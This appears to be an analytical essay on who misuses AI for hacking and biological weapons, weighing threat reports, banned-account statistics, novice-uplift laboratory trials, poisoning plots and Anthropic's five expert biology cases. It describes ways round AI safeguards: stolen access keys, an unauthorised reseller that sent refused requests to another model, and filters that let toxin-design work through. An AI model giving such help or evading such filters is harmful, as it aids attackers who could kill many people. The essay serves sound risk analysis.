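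The selection also affects comparisons over time. Anthropic led with a criminal in August 2025, devoted a whole report to a state-sponsored group that November, and published a list with more criminals than spies in September 2026. The company could have caught the same mixture of attackers throughout, so these publications don't establish that states dominated in late 2025 or faded afterwards.

### What 832 banned accounts can settle

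Anthropic has a larger sample, the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues scored. Those accounts are also a selected group, but they are a much better basis for studying trends than six groups.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year beginning March 2025 to 56 percent in the second half. Guru and colleagues saw more specialised attackers building tools for break-ins, but also more people of low and middling skill using Claude during live operations, when previously they had mostly used it to prepare. The second change is what we would expect if weaker attackers were catching up.

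The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If investigators became better at finding dangerous accounts, those accounts would make up a larger share of the sample even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed. The score also includes the model's contribution to the harm, and models improved over the year, so an attacker with the same skills and aims could have moved up a category. That would be a real increase in risk, but it wouldn't mean that a new kind of person had started hacking.

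Most attackers still used Claude for preparation, especially for writing malicious software, which 560 of the 832 accounts did. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those accounts averaged 56.4 on the 100-point scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score, at 0.28. A straight-line relationship with skill therefore accounts for about 8 percent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. An investigator who knew only that an account belonged to an expert could infer little about how dangerous it was.

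There are two reasons to think the true link is somewhat stronger. First, investigators may notice amateurs only when they do something alarming, but document skilled hackers even when they do routine work. The sample would then contain the most dangerous amateurs and a representative mix of professionals, which would make skill look less important than it is. Second, investigators had to judge skill partly from what people did with Claude. They may have given some amateurs high skill ratings for work that a model did, and errors of that kind usually weaken a correlation.

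The written analysis by Guru and colleagues gives neither the number of accounts nor the average score for state-linked groups, criminals or political activists, so the largest published study of AI-enabled hackers leaves the main question unanswered. The rise from 33 to 56 percent could have come mostly from criminals, mostly from spies, or from both equally.

A breakdown with a large "unknown" category would still be useful. Anthropic's investigators included a threat profile of the attacker in every score, so they must have had some idea who many of the attackers were.

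### Who gets watched and who gets a name

Security companies have tracked some state-linked groups for many years and keep records of their tools, habits and preferred targets, so they can recognise these groups when they try something new. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names government-backed groups including Calanque Ion, an Iranian group that other companies call APT42, and Ravine Castle, a Chinese group also called APT24. When such a group starts using AI, analysts already have a name to report it under.

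Attacks by newer criminals are harder to attribute. For example, SecurityWeek identifies the attacker who stole thousands of logins in under six hours as TeamPCP, a criminal group that plants malicious code in software other programmers rely on. SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News leave that attacker unnamed and treat TeamPCP as a separate part of Google's report. Since journalists reading the same report disagree about who was responsible, a table of named groups is bound to miscount some criminals.

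Commercial incentives also distort public threat reporting. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay examined a decade of public threat reports from security companies and independent research centres. They found that companies concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. They argued that companies' public reports serve as advertising as well as intelligence, and that scholars who rely on them therefore see a truncated sample of attacks.

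This supports the suspicion that published cases overrepresent impressive attackers, who are usually states. It doesn't show that the real share of states is lower, because many of the neglected attacks on civil society come from governments spying on dissidents and journalists. A company that ignores charities will therefore miss state-linked hacking too. The finding is a more direct reason to doubt any ranking based on published cases.

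A security company mostly sees attacks on its customers, whereas Anthropic and Google can see what attackers ask their models to do, whoever the victim is. That should make AI developers less likely to overlook victims who can't afford a security company. But they also have an interest in which cases they publicize, because catching a foreign spy agency makes their model look powerful and their safety team look alert in a way that banning a teenager doesn't.

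### Sophistication no longer reveals the attacker

If an operation needed custom tools, patience and a large staff, investigators could once reasonably infer that a government was probably paying for it. Anthropic's investigators stopped trusting that inference after seeing a hacktivist, criminals and a state espionage group all run campaigns against several victims in much the same way. They had already written in August 2025 that an attack's complexity no longer indicates the attacker's skill. Anthropic now thinks the main difference between state and criminal attackers is their intent.

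That usefully corrects the older habit, but intent is also an imperfect guide. Midnight Neptune, a North Korean group that Google tracks, uses AI to steal cryptocurrency, according to SecurityWeek. Judged only by what it steals, it would look like an ordinary criminal group. A government could also pose as a hacktivist by stealing a party's donor list and publishing it under a political slogan.

Stolen access keys make the problem worse. An attacker with a stolen key uses the model for free, and the activity is recorded under the owner's name. GTG-50029 worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone counting suspicious accounts would at first attribute these attacks to ordinary businesses, and investigators have to notice the theft before they can ask which class the attacker belongs to.

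### States may simply hide better

But if analysts miss many attackers, the missing ones could just as well be spies. Intelligence services have strong reasons to stay hidden and the money to do it. A criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, and a hacktivist usually wants publicity, but a spy who has copied a ministry's mail wants nobody to know. Analysts are therefore more likely to learn of crime than of successful espionage, which may never appear in any count.

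One way to hide is to avoid commercial services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so no developer sees what they type. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group linked to China, of installing such models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The group had spent years targeting academic, medical and military research institutions. That activity would not appear in Anthropic's banned accounts or Google's records of Gemini use. Google learned of it by other means, and presumably doesn't learn of every case.

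Criminals can also run AI models privately. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed login to rent powerful graphics processors, of a kind that can run AI models, at a victim's expense. But an intelligence service that needs secrecy has more reason than a thief to accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy. If the most careful state operators have already moved to their own machines, AI companies now catch only the careless or impatient ones.

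The style of the attacks may also skew the record toward criminals. Otto reported Google's finding that the tools behind the first fully automated attack gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of traces. That is acceptable to someone stealing logins for a few hours, but not to a group hoping to read an embassy's mail for two years. Defenders will therefore find fast, noisy uses of AI more easily than slow, quiet ones, and the noisy uses suit criminals better.

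The same published record can fit very different numbers of state and criminal operations, depending on what share of each companies catch and publish. Suppose they publish 20 state-linked cases and 20 criminal ones in a year. If they catch and publish half of state operations but only 5% of criminal ones, there were 40 state operations and 400 criminal ones. If the shares are 5% and 20%, there were 400 state operations and 100 criminal ones. Nobody knows the actual shares well enough to say which pair of totals is closer to the truth.

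Criminals and individuals very likely make up most of the people misusing AI to hack, because anyone can take up hacking for money or a cause, while intelligence services have limited staff. How much harm each group adds is much less certain. The non-state cases have the most victims and include the clearest example of someone who could do nothing without AI, the ransomware seller. The state-linked cases include the more valuable military secrets, and other state operations may remain hidden. A developer that left criminals or lone activists out of its safety case as too unskilled to matter would be ignoring several of the best-documented attacks of 2026, which are no less serious however many state operations are hidden.

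## The case that novices are the main worry in biology

There are many AI-enabled cyberattacks to study, but biology has only a few cases, none of them a successful mass attack. People who worry most about novices therefore argue from how many people have the skill and the intent. Far more people lack the skill to make a biological weapon than have it, so most of the tiny share who want to kill strangers on a large scale must lack it too. On this view, their lack of expertise has protected everyone else so far, and an AI model that supplied enough expertise would give them the means to commit mass murder.

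To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 5 billion people have no relevant training and 1 million do, and one person in ten million in each group wants to cause mass death.

| | Untrained people | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number who want mass death | 500 | 0.1 |
| Chance that each succeeds without AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that each succeeds with AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
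| Expected successes without AI | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Successes added by AI | 0.495 | 0.04 |

Without AI, trained people are the bigger danger here, even though there probably isn't a single one who wants to attack. With AI, novices add about twelve times as much danger as trained people do, but only if AI makes a novice a hundred times more likely to succeed. If AI only doubled their chances, novices would add 0.005 expected successes, an eighth of what trained people add. Despite their numbers, novices become the main worry only if AI helps them enormously, because each one starts with almost no chance of success.

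The argument also assumes that novices fail because they lack expertise. If most of them would give up anyway for lack of money, materials or patience, better instruction from AI won't change much.

### Lower barriers and higher ceilings

The argument that novices are the main worry usually starts from a distinction that *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) draws between two kinds of AI. Large language models such as ChatGPT lower the barrier to misuse by making existing knowledge available to people who lack it. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design new proteins, raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that a skilled group could do. Sandbrink didn't expect the two to stay separate, because a chatbot that can operate a design tool would let more people do that much harm.

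Sandbrink expected language models to help beginners by explaining a subject at the right level and raising points they didn't know to ask about. Models could also help with planning, coach someone through an experiment, and suggest why it failed. Later models might direct laboratory robots and remove much of the handwork. Sandbrink added that AI could make laboratory work look achievable even if its help is poor. More people may then try it, and one of them may succeed.

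The historical examples in the paper fit the argument poorly because none of the scientists was a novice. The lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, had a PhD in virology and still failed to make an anthrax weapon despite having relevant written protocols. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist, and Iraq's researchers worked for a government. A chatbot might have helped any of them. Their failures are good evidence that the barrier is high, and also a reason to doubt that a model which could have helped a struggling virologist succeed would be enough for somebody who has never worked in a laboratory.

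Much of the barrier may consist of tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down or can't put into words. Sandbrink thought chatbots could pass on unwritten adjustments to a method, and knowledge scattered across several specialities, but would help little with physical skills such as handling a pipette. Sandbrink acknowledged in 2023 that this was largely speculation. In one early exercise, students without scientific training spent an hour planning with chatbots and got worryingly far, but the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet.

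### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest experiment with a comparison group took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, an American research nonprofit, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the tasks together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that can't reproduce on its own and is easier to make than influenza.

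The researchers assigned participants at random to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen requests. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a description of each goal and almost no other guidance. They had to find methods and choose the right materials themselves, and they couldn't ask anyone for help. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

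The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The P-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
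|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 people. Cell growing came closest (P = 0.059), and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at cell growing, compared with 63 percent of those without. That difference was significant, but leaving out people who quit can distort a comparison between randomly assigned groups. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group had a higher completion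 rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, while Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.

After seeing the results, the team combined the five tasks in a single statistical model. The best estimate was that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 percent. The upper end matters most for the argument about novices. In the invented example, multiplying untrained people's chances by 2.62 would add about a fifth as much danger as AI adds through trained people. But a real attack involves more than one task, and modest gains at each step could multiply.

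The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The team had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

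It is also hard to say whether the trial overstated or understated novices' ability. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do in secret and with a dangerous agent. Some tasks were also simpler than those an attacker would face, and half the participants came from biological fields, so they were probably more capable than most novices. On the other hand, they worked only four hours a day for eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could spend two years on the project.

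The internet-only group's results are also a problem for the argument, because five people with hardly any training and no AI completed all three core tasks. If one novice in fifteen can do that in eight weeks with search engines and YouTube, a lack of laboratory skill can't be the only reason attacks are so rare. A dangerous virus would be harder to make, but something else, perhaps the difficulty of getting materials, must also hold back many would-be attackers.

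### What forecasters expected

Most experts expected AI to make a bigger difference than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

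The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent once they knew the result. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. When the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, their median estimate rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success therefore roughly doubled their original estimate of the risk, which is sensible if they think skill is one barrier among several.

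### Better answers at a desk

On computer-based tasks, AI helps novices much more clearly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent for novices with only the internet and over 17 percent for those with AI, a large gain of about three and a half times. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

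Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is generally as good as a virologist. More tellingly, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were lowering the scores at least some of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90 percent of people with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This suggests that refusals weren't a serious obstacle for most of them. Zhang and colleagues go further and read it as evidence that the safeguards hardly worked, but people who don't mention a problem may still have had one.

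Other desk studies have produced mixed results. In 2024 RAND and OpenAI each asked people to plan attacks on paper, and neither found a statistically significant advantage from the models of the time. Anthropic's later trials found a notable gain in planning how to acquire a weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that those trials contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, which it released with biological filters in May 2025. They also note that some earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants.

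### Why the desk and the laboratory disagree

The simplest explanation is that laboratory work involves more than answering questions. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People can learn things from watching a procedure done properly that they can't learn from reading about it. AI's relative advantage was smallest in measuring liquids with a pipette, as Sandbrink's account of physical skill would predict, although most people in both groups managed that task.

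Novices may also be bad at getting help from a model. Experts write most test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. If poor use were the whole explanation, heavier users should have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no sign of that in the cell-growing task. The AI group's faith in AI declined between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

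Building a virus requires every step to work, so bad advice on one step can also cancel good advice on the others. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed without it. It didn't help people finish assembling DNA, which more than 80 percent of both groups failed to do, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for that task. A test scored question by question would still have credited the AI group for its progress with cells.

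The desk study contains a hint that the models mainly help novices find and combine information. On one long virology problem, the researchers gave everybody the scientific paper that the solution depended on, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. The group with AI scored 0.534, and the group without it scored 0.582. This is only a hint because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that problem, and the models sometimes refused to help.

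The Active Site trial is the more direct evidence about physical work, because its participants could also use the models' desk skills and still gained little. A smaller laboratory test provides weak evidence the other way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task using harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about one time in four.

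After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five without AI also succeeded, but the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the test can't show what novices would achieve alone. The researchers' observations are more useful. In an early version, volunteers used a model that accepted video and speech, and they repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

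### Newer models

All these trials used models that are now more than a year old. The largest gap in the evidence is that there seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In reflections published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial explains why this gap is likely to persist. Companies have days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, but the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. The trial cost $1.9 million, so money was less of an obstacle than finding people who could run it.

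The METR researcher proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Until somebody does, the main substitute is a forecast. After seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts are modest, but the panel had overestimated the effect once and may have overcorrected. Novices have also had another year to learn how to use the models. The older models already did better on many desk problems alone than when novices used them, so progress may come from models that need less from the person at the bench, though nobody has measured how far that has gone.

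Repeating the trial would not settle the dispute about whom to test. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that gains for experts matter more and will come first.

### Plots in which somebody used a chatbot

If AI were already turning novices into attackers, we should see failed plots in police records. A few public cases from late 2025 and 2026 involve a chatbot and a poison, and there may well be others the press hasn't reported.

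The most serious case is a plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up in November 2025. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes a doctor from Hyderabad and two younger accomplices who allegedly planned mass poisonings with ricin, a toxin from castor beans, for the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. Targets included water supplies, temple food and crowded markets. Police sources told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that the doctor had begun preparing the toxin, but investigators concluded that he hadn't yet isolated it.

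AI played a small part in this plot. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that the doctor followed detailed instructions from a handler, and used ChatGPT alongside ordinary search engines to research materials and where to get them. Without ChatGPT, he would still have had the instructions, and his research would have taken slightly more reading. He is also not a clear example of a novice, because he had a medical degree, though he ran a restaurant and had no known training in making toxins.

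In the second case, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer in June 2026. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a republished BBC report, cites police as saying that he had spent almost two months telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack other people, and had researched poisons including ricin. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances. The man denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. As of mid-September, prosecutors had filed no charges and he was free under electronic monitoring.

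In a third case, an American man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step help with a plan to poison him, according to KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). These are only allegations, and the case may not belong here because the poison could have been an ordinary chemical.

None of the three cases is known to have involved a contagious disease, and only the Indian plotters had a developed plan for mass killing. Ricin plots are also much older than chatbots. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, a little under one a year, none of which caused mass casualties. Two more in which someone consulted ChatGPT are not a visible increase. People planning poisonings used to consult books and search engines, and some now also ask chatbots.

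There is more evidence of people asking AI how to make biological weapons than of people trying to make them. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make biological weapons and poisons. Experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate enough to use in a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't tell the police.

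The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, another account of the same investigation, adds that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered that rating in the autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers.

This supports the first part of the argument, that a very large population of users will include some who ask for such things, but it is weak evidence of how many were serious. Students, novelists, journalists and people testing the filters all ask alarming questions, and so do people in a dark mood who will never act on them. Someone who gets a detailed answer may also be unable to act on it. In the Active Site trial, people could ask models without safety filters whatever they liked for eight weeks, and about 95 percent still didn't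 complete the core tasks.

### What a quiet record can show

Defenders of the argument reply that an absence of attacks proves very little about rare catastrophes, and on that narrow point they are right. If novices with AI had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 96 percent chance of seeing none in four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 99.6 percent. Four years is too short to distinguish between those two risks. Yet if a catastrophe killed 100,000 people, the higher risk would mean an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and the lower one 100.

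But the argument also predicts failed attempts. If one serious attempt in a hundred succeeds, a 1 percent yearly risk implies about one serious attempt a year. If one in a thousand succeeds, it implies about ten a year, or forty since ChatGPT appeared. Some of those should have come to light, because people who work with dangerous materials buy unusual things and set up odd laboratories, and investigators look for these signs. The public record contains one attempt that clearly aimed at mass casualties, and it involved a toxin and a human instructor. Either serious attempts are very rare or investigators are missing most of them. The laboratory results make it hard to believe that novices with mid-2025 models would succeed often enough for a few attempts to create a 1 percent yearly risk.

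So the lack of recorded attacks is moderate evidence that AI hadn't made novices very dangerous by 2025, but much weaker evidence about later models. If a model one day gets novices past the step that now stops most of them, there won't have been any warning in the years before its release. Investigators may also see less of a plot's early stages because, as Alexe points out, a plotter who runs a model privately can read and plan unobserved.

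That makes it risky to wait for a wave of failed plots before protecting a model. The METR researcher suspects that the recent biological filters took teams of engineers months to build, and argues that companies should have such safeguards tested and ready before a trial finds a large effect. A company that started work only after the first near miss would leave its model unprotected for those months, when hundreds of people are already known to be asking.

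## The case that trained scientists and state programmes matter more in biology

A model that can't get most beginners through the laboratory work may still help people who do that work for a living. A trained virologist knows what to ask, can often tell when an answer is wrong, and already has a laboratory, materials and colleagues. People who worry most about experts therefore expect experts to benefit from each improvement in AI before novices do. If they are right, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get its warning months or years after specialists started using the same abilities.

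Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must work. A specialist has a 90 percent chance at four of them and a 20 percent chance at the fifth, which belongs to another field. A novice has a 20 percent chance at every step. If AI raises the chance at the fifth step to 60 percent for both people, each becomes three times as likely to finish. The specialist's chance of finishing rises from 13 to 39 percent and the novice's from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the specialist gains roughly 400 times as much in absolute terms.

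Novices would still add more danger overall if those willing to attack outnumbered willing specialists by more than 400 to one, which is possible because so few people have the training. But past attacks suggest that some specialists are willing. Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist, and the FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though the suspect died before any trial.

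Counting willing individuals also leaves out governments. A government that wants a weapon can hire ordinary scientists and not tell them what the work is for, so it doesn't need to find any who want mass death. Anthropic points out that most of the scientists in the Soviet programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Yet a specialist may have little left to gain. AI only speeds up the work of someone who can already do all five steps, and a state programme can fill gaps by hiring. The argument is most convincing for people in between, such as a small team missing one or two of the skills it needs.

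Researchers have found it harder to test how much AI helps experts than how much it helps novices. Hong and colleagues could divide 153 beginners at random because beginners have roughly the same level of skill, whereas experts can range from a recent PhD to a professor with twenty years in virology. One solution would be to have each expert do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. Half the experts would use AI first, in case practice improves performance on the second task. Another would be to recruit about a hundred experts and rely on random assignment to balance the groups. The experts in the desk study by Zhang and colleagues had no AI, so the study can't show how much AI would have helped them. For now, the best evidence about experts comes from an AI company's observations of what they have done.

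### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company believes no other firm had published such evidence. All five cases involved working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and the company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

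| Research | Stated link to a state | What Claude contributed | What the filters stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Planned for a military institute | Later, editing | The original grant request |
| Bird flu in mammals | None | Planning, data analysis and editing | Use of stronger models |
| Viruses of the smallpox family | State-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Nothing |
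| Venom toxins | State-supported programme | A catalogue of toxins and design software | Very little |
| Redesigned toxins | National research programme | Research help and progress reports | Very little |

In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or enhanced properties. Such work is dual-use, meaning its results could be used for medicine or defence, but also for a weapon. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but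 he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

The filter blocked every exchange connected with that request. Anthropic's investigators then traced the request to an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The company banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days. The filter prevented Claude from helping with the application, but the service also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so the applicants may have got the same help elsewhere.

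The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later edited some of its written results. Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The later documents emphasised functions that the altered virus had lost, not gained. The published account doesn't show whether the work had become less dangerous or the researchers had chosen milder words.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and why it can cause severe disease outside the lungs. Related strains have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently between people. Understanding how that could change would help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early. It could also help somebody create a dangerous strain, and a laboratory accident could do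 great harm.

The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models, because filters on the stronger models cover this subject. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and "primarily clerical", but the help it lists includes proposing and designing studies, which few scientists would call clerical. The safer reading is that the models helped with real scientific work but weren't very good at it. The plans were at a very early stage, though the group probably had samples of the virus.

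In the smallpox-family case, a more capable model, Opus 5, did more of the reasoning. It drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The application described live viruses and high-containment facilities at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

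This is the clearest example of AI saving an expert's time, but the time saved may be a small part of the whole project. If a scientist would have needed a month to write the application and the research takes three years, Opus 5 shortened the project by about 3 percent. Its hypothesis might matter more than the time saved, if it was better than the applicant's own would have been. Anthropic doesn't say how good the hypothesis was or whether anyone funded the work.

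The last two cases involved toxins, which can poison people but don't spread between them. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and software for designing new molecules from them. The declared purpose was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. The other researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins by computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. That researcher also had Claude help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

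### Why the toxin projects went ahead

The filters did little to stop either toxin project, and Anthropic writes that "this was by design". The filters are meant to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons capable of a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds.

But a filter screens requests and can't verify a user's expertise, so the subject of the work must explain most of the difference in what was blocked. The bird flu researcher was an expert too, and the filters kept that project off the stronger models. A novice asking about an unfamiliar toxin might also have got an answer, though few novices could do anything with it. Anthropic had built its filters with inexperienced attackers in mind, but in practice they blocked experts and novices alike on some subjects and hardly anybody on others.

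Excluding experts from a misuse safety case is therefore different from excluding new toxins, and a developer may do the second without noticing. If its safeguards cover only a list of known agents, the safety case leaves out any attacker who works outside the list, whatever their training. In practice, those attackers are mostly experts, because they are the people who can invent an unlisted agent.

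Anthropic once had good reason to concentrate on novices, because its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By September 2026, the company could no longer give that assurance about its newest models, and it had released Claude Fable 5 with filters that cover a much wider range of dual-use biology. None of the five cases involved Fable, so they don't show how well the wider filters work.

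Wider filters also obstruct more medical research. Botulinum toxin, which several countries once tried to make into a weapon, now treats migraines in tiny doses. Blocking all work on paralysing molecules would obstruct such research, but allowing all of it would help anyone who could describe a weapon as a drug. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably identify intent in such fields, and that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

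Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases in May 2026 because the researchers had used Claude from unsupported regions; the toxin research itself had little to do with the decision. A scientist in a supported country could have done the same research with the same models, and the filters would probably have let most of it through.

### What the sweep counted

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for dual use. Claude's contribution ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

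The sweep is better evidence than the five cases because the investigators counted the harmless projects too. But they looked only at state institutions, so the result can't show whether states do more worrying biology with Claude than companies, private universities or lone scientists do. "Some" could mean three projects or fifteen. There is no figure for comparable institutions in the United States or Europe, where scientists also do plenty of dual-use research. If a similar share of projects there would worry an investigator, then the investigators found normal virology in countries the US government distrusts.

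Calculating a rate from the figure of 35 would also require knowing how many research groups those institutions have, how many use AI, and how many use it through another company or on their own computers. Anthropic can see only activity on its own models, and only what it managed to link to those institutions.

The five cases are also unlikely to be representative. Anthropic published them to illustrate hard judgements, so they lean towards work that is both advanced and ambiguous. A beginner who asks for a well-known poison and is refused wouldn't make an interesting case study. The *Wall Street Journal* investigation of July 2026 found hundreds of ChatGPT users asking about poisons and biological weapons, which gives nearly the opposite impression of who is asking. The two companies may have different users, but more likely the investigators were looking for different people.

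Some of the incriminating details are also weaker evidence than they look. All five cases involved efforts to get around regional restrictions, but anyone in an unsupported country has to do that to use Claude, including a scientist studying breast cancer. The vague progress reports are better evidence of secrecy, but scientists hide results from competitors, and governments classify defensive as well as offensive research. In the venom case, Anthropic adds that international compliance assessments raise concerns about that class of toxins in that country, and about the use of AI there. Those concerns are a fair reason to look harder at the project, but the case is not independent support for the assessments, because they helped make it look suspicious.

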